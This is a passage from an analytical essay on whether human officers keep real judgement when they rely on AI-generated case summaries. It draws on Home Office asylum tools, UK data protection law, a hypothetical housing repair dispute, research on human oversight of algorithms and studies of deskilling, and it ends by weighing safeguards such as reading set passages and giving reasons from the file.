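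The Home Office could answer that its decisions rely on the interview transcript, which applicants can obtain. In response to a freedom of information request, it has already said that it won't tell applicants about the summary, because the summary is "an additional aide" and the officer must still review the full transcript. The summary is much like a colleague's briefing note if officers do read everything, but the comparison with the economic model is much stronger if they rely on the summary to learn the applicant's story.

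Applicants can also challenge the summaries under data protection law, which depends less on how officers use them. A summary of someone's interview is their personal data, whether or not the decision is automated. The UK GDPR requires organisations to process personal data transparently and accurately, and gives people the right to see it and have mistakes corrected. The barristers conclude that the Home Office breaches these rules if its summaries are inaccurate, if it doesn't tell applicants about the tool, or if it doesn't let them see and correct the output.

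An exemption covers cases where these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it would apply here. An applicant could also ask for the summary under the right of access, although few will do so if they don't know it exists.

Once the postponed duties apply, an EU asylum authority that uses a high-risk tool to help make decisions will have to tell applicants that it does. If Article 6(3) exempts the tool, the authority won't have to. Johari points out that the EU's new Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since 12 June 2026, doesn't require authorities to disclose their use of AI either.

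### The response since March

According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, Open Rights Group thinks the opinion opens the way for applicants to bring legal challenges. An applicant would need evidence of how the summary affected the decision on their claim, which is hard to get without seeing the summary. The Home Office has since released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments.

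The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may also examine the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year, but would not confirm which were under consideration. The inspector can report and make recommendations to the Home Secretary, but cannot rule that a decision was unlawful.

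## Whether approving a summary leaves the judgement with the person

A housing officer who reads only the summary can still order or refuse the repair, and that authority could satisfy most legal tests of human involvement. But having it doesn't establish how much of the judgement is the officer's own.

Suppose the council orders a repair when a landlord has known about a defect for three months without fixing it, and the officer decides the damp case on 20 May. The summary includes the landlord's claim that he first heard of the damp in April, but omits the tenant's message of 3 February about the gutter, which is on page 36 of the file. The officer checks every sentence of the summary against its source page, finds each one supported, and refuses the repair. But the omitted message shows that the landlord had known for 15 weeks, so the officer should have ordered the repair.

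### The selection argument

The case against relying on this kind of check has four premises:

1. The outcome can depend on which facts the officer considers.
2. An officer who works from a summary mainly considers the facts in it.
3. Checking each sentence against the file can remove a fact from that set but rarely adds one.
4. Choosing the relevant facts is part of judging the case.

If all four are true, an officer can verify every sentence and still leave part of the judgement to the tool.

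The first premise is true of some facts and not others. Leaving out the dehumidifier would not have changed the decision on 20 May, while leaving out the February message reversed it. The officer cannot tell from the page whether it leaves out something harmless or something serious.

The second premise is obviously true of an officer who reads nothing else. For someone who also reads the file, the evidence is indirect. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, and Green reports that people do this without realising it. A doctor interviewed for *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of attitudes to decision-support software, complained that AI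 "only shows me one road". The size of the effect may differ for summaries, because they shorten the file instead of adding a number to it.

A good officer can also find what the summary left out by reading it sceptically. An officer who reads "the landlord says" may ask what the tenant says about the same date, and open the tenant's pages to find out.

The third premise describes only one kind of check. An officer who reads the tenant's ten pages first, or works through a list of facts missing from the summary, can add to the set.

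Some selection is clerical, such as dropping a duplicate letter, but deciding whether a text message counts as telling the landlord about a defect takes judgement, because it means applying the council's rule to the evidence. The officer can decide in advance what is relevant. If the officer asks the AI to "List every date on which either party mentioned the damp or the gutter, with page numbers", the officer has made that decision, and a missing date is a mistake in carrying out the instruction. If the request is only "Summarise this file", it is possible that nobody has decided what is relevant to this case.

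The argument is therefore a sound objection to the check on 20 May, but not to every use of a summary. Even then, the officer still applied the three-month rule, so the tool didn't make the whole decision. It settled the question of when the landlord first knew, and in this case the answer determined the outcome.

### The case for relying on a checked summary

People made decisions from other people's summaries long before language models. Ministers read briefs by civil servants, and hospital consultants hear a junior doctor's account of a patient. Relying on someone else's selection of information does not always mean giving up the judgement, because otherwise most senior officials would already have given up theirs.

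The philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer some support for this reply in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). In their view, a person can control an outcome without directly controlling each step. One of their examples is an airline pilot, who can't inspect every part of the aircraft and has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors.

But the pilot's reliance is reasonable because other people have inspected the aircraft. The equivalent for the housing officer is a tool that someone has tested for omissions on files like this one. If a colleague had written the brief, the officer could also ask why page 36 isn't in it, and the colleague could be disciplined or trained. A language model will answer that question too, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what caused the omission.

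The second reply is that officers who read everything also miss things. Suppose a tired officer who reads all 40 pages notices the February message 70% of the time, and the tool includes it in 90% of its summaries. The tenant would then do better with an officer who read only the summary. If the misses were independent, an officer who read both would overlook the message only 3% of the time (0.30 × 0.10).

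This is a strong argument for using the tool, but it concerns accuracy, not whose judgement it is. The tenant may reasonably care more about getting the gutter fixed than about who made the judgement. Whose judgement it was matters more when the decision is wrong, because someone then has to explain why the February message did not affect it. The officer can say they thought the message too vague, and defend or change that view, only if they read it.

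The third reply is that a reviewer who can open the file and overrule the tool keeps control. That control depends on the reviewer having a reason to open the file. On 20 May the officer could have opened it and found page 36, but nothing in the check indicated that there was anything to find.

### Whether the power to overrule is enough

Green examined this third reply by surveying 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement. Others require that a person keep the final say. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, meaning the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information.

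Green argues that policies requiring human oversight have two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. When American judges overruled risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Second, the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. Green also cites a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

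Most of this evidence concerns predictions, which are harder to check than summaries. A housing officer can check a summary's claim about 14 May against the landlord's log, but a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year. Green's first flaw therefore applies less to unsupported claims in a summary than to predictions, but it applies almost fully to omissions, which the officer can't look up.

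Green also identifies a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that worried the court.

A summary may avoid this dilemma, because it can save time without changing any decision. As with the Home Office's tool, that depends on the officer still reading everything.

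Green would require the council to publish a written justification for the tool, with evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would have to review and approve it before any officer used the tool. For the damp case, the evidence would have to include how often officers notice a missing report date. A council that had tested only for unsupported claims could not have provided that figure, and the gap would have been discovered before 20 May.

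### Who gets the blame

If the tenant complains, the council will find the officer's approval on the summary and their name on the refusal. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame can fall on the nearest person when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

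One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, although the operators had acted on wrong information and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

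The housing summary also lacks a gauge, because nothing on the page shows how much of the file it leaves out. But the officer could have turned to page 36, whereas the operators couldn't see into the tank. Whether it is fair to blame the officer depends largely on how much time they had. If managers allowed ten minutes for a file that takes an hour to read, they effectively decided that the officer wouldn't read it.

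Elish's account of aviation fits the damp case more closely. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot appears to have failed. Similarly, a supplier that tests its tool for unsupported claims could find nothing wrong with the summary of 20 May, so only the officer would appear to have failed.

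Elish studied a few well-known accidents and how people perceived them, so her work doesn't show how often this happens or who is legally liable. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the press took notice. A bad housing summary is also unlikely to make headlines, which gives a council time to check whether the same omission appears in other officers' cases.

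### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account of control for autonomous weapons and extended it to other automated systems. In their account, control is not judged by whether a person was present or could intervene. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) likewise warns that involving a person guarantees little when a system works too fast, or on too large a scale, for people to follow.

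The account sets two necessary conditions. The first, **tracking**, requires that the system respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "The system" here includes the people who use the tool. For the damp case, the condition amounts to two statements about what would happen if the file were different:

- If the tenant had reported the gutter in February, the officer would treat the landlord as having known since February.
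- If the tenant had not reported it until April, the officer would not.

The arrangement on 20 May fails the first condition. The officer would have refused the repair whether or not the message was in the file, so the decision did not depend on the fact that was decisive under the council's own rule. If the officer had read page 36, the arrangement as a whole would have met the condition, even with the same defective summary.

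A tool can also give right answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. A summarising tool might give the correct date of a complaint in a hundred files because tenants usually put it in the first letter, then miss a date given in a text message near the end of a file. A council could test for this by moving the same complaint to different pages and documents and checking whether its date still appears in the summary.

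The second condition, **tracing**, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Two people who each understand only one of these things do not meet the condition. Suppose the supplier knows that the tool often drops text messages but assumes officers will catch the omissions, while the officer accepts responsibility for the decision but believes the summary is complete. Neither meets the condition, although both acted in good faith. Telling officers the tool's measured omission rate, separately for letters and text messages, would give them much of the understanding they lack.

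This account is more favourable to summaries than the selection argument. It would allow an officer to rely on a tool that reliably picks out the facts the council's rule depends on, provided the officer understands where it fails. It doesn't settle how reliable the tool must be or whose reasons count. A tool could respond very well to a manager's wish to close cases quickly, for example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad goals.

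### Whether regular use erodes the skill

All three replies in favour of summaries depend on the officer being able to read the file well if necessary. Officers may lose that ability if they stop using it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

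*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections: the patients differed between the two periods, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, did not change. Without a comparison group, the season or an unrecorded difference between patients could still explain the fall in the detection rate.

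A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors found more growths while using AI, but showed no significant change once they stopped.

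The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the study measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a decline, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues found no benefit from the AI in this group either, and doctors who gain nothing from a tool may not come to depend on it.

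Experiments with text are closer to an officer's work but much shorter. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave 104 people an AI assistant for five reading comprehension problems, then took it away for three more. Another 97 people had no assistant. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), across Liu's trials, which included 1,222 people, those who had lost the assistant scored about 0.42 standard deviations lower than those who never had it. That would put a typical person from the AI group at about the 34th percentile of the group without AI. Reduced effort is a more likely explanation than lost skill, because people can hardly lose the ability to read after a few minutes of assistance.

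A trial with law students found the opposite. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 students combined source materials, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that those who used AI early did better in later stages, even when neither group had AI. Of these tests, this one is the closest to working from a case file, but it measured how well students understood one set of materials, not whether months of AI use changed how they read the next set.

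How people use the AI may explain some of the disagreement. In Liu's trials, the decline was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, mostly among people who had used it to explain concepts. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who more often asked for complete answers tended to do worse on a later test. These comparisons are not conclusive, because people chose how to use the assistant, and weaker learners may ask for more answers.

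The loss of skill could be greater for documents than for colonoscopy, because a summary is much closer to a complete answer than to a hint. The colonoscopy doctors still examined the whole bowel with the AI running, while an officer who reads only summaries stops practising the search for relevant facts. But officers also read letters and emails all day, which gives them incidental practice that doctors don't get with colonoscopy. The evidence justifies measuring how well officers read unaided before they start using a tool and again a year later, but it doesn't justify claiming that summaries have already made them worse.

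### Arrangements beyond checking the output

A council could add four safeguards, which answer different objections. The times assume, as before, that the 40 pages take an hour to read.

| Arrangement | Objection it mainly answers | Cost for the housing file |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties can correct the summary | The tool chose the facts | A week's delay and some new arguments |
| The officer reads set passages in full | The tool chose the facts, and officers lose practice | About 24 minutes for 16 pages |
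| The officer gives reasons from the file | Nobody can trace the decision to the evidence | Perhaps ten minutes |
| The officer works without a summary | The tool influences the decision at all | An hour |

If asked to correct the summary, the tenant would probably notice that the February message was missing, because they sent it. No officer or second AI has that advantage. But the tenant can't notice that the tool left out a damaging admission from one of the landlord's letters unless they have seen the letter. They may also not know that the date matters, so the council should send its three-month rule with the summary.

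Green criticises laws that let people ask for human review only after an automated decision has harmed them, because many lack the means or knowledge to ask. Sending every summary before the decision avoids the delay, but still favours people who read English easily and have time to reply. The landlord must have the same chance to comment, and may have a lawyer. If someone doesn't reply, the council should therefore draw no conclusion about whether they agree that the summary is complete.

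**Reading key passages** works only if the council chooses them by a rule that doesn't depend on the tool. If the tool picks the passages, the selection argument applies to them too. For a repair dispute, the rule could be to read both parties' statements and every message between them. In the housing file, that might be the tenant's ten pages and six of the landlord's, including page 36.

The officer could also read four pages chosen at random from the remaining 24. Each page would have only a 17% chance of being read, so this would do little to protect the tenant. But it would keep the officer in practice and, over many cases, show what the rule tends to miss.

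The officer could be required to justify the decision with page numbers from the file, without referring to the summary. But an officer could copy the page numbers from the tool's links, and a refusal that cites the landlord's April letter would look well supported. A better version would also require the officer to cite the strongest evidence against the decision from the losing party's pages. To do this on 20 May, the officer would have had to look through the tenant's ten pages.

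Green mentions that some agencies require staff to justify in writing any decision to overrule an algorithm. Applied to summaries, this rule could discourage officers from disagreeing with the tool, because agreeing would be less work. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people rejected fewer values when rejecting one meant extra typing. The council should therefore ask for reasons in every case. Those reasons also help with the problem of blame, especially if the record includes how long the officer had for the file, since a reader can then tell a careless officer from an overloaded one.

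Green proposes judging whether to use an algorithm in a decision by how much the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in testing. When the need for discretion is high, Green argues that people should decide alone if the algorithm is not trustworthy. If it is trustworthy, people should still do most of the work, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

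The damp case needs discretion because the officer has to weigh two conflicting accounts. Green's approach would rule out a summary from an untested tool. A tool that had passed tests for omissions might be acceptable for finding dates, but not for describing how cooperative each party had been.

Green would also ban some uses however accurate the algorithm is. Summaries for decisions that depend mainly on whether someone is telling the truth are a plausible candidate. In an asylum interview, the evidence includes how the applicant answered, what they corrected, and what the officer had just asked. Even an accurate summary removes most of that. The kind of index the barristers suggested would avoid this problem and still save some time.

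Without summaries, an officer has to read all 40 pages of a file instead of the 16 set pages, which takes 36 minutes longer. Over 1,000 files, that adds 600 hours, or nearly four months of one officer's work. The officer will also sometimes miss things that a summary would have included. Staff may also ignore a ban, since inspectors found that some asylum staff had already used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately. A council that forbids summaries for its hardest cases also has to give officers the hour it takes to read each full file.
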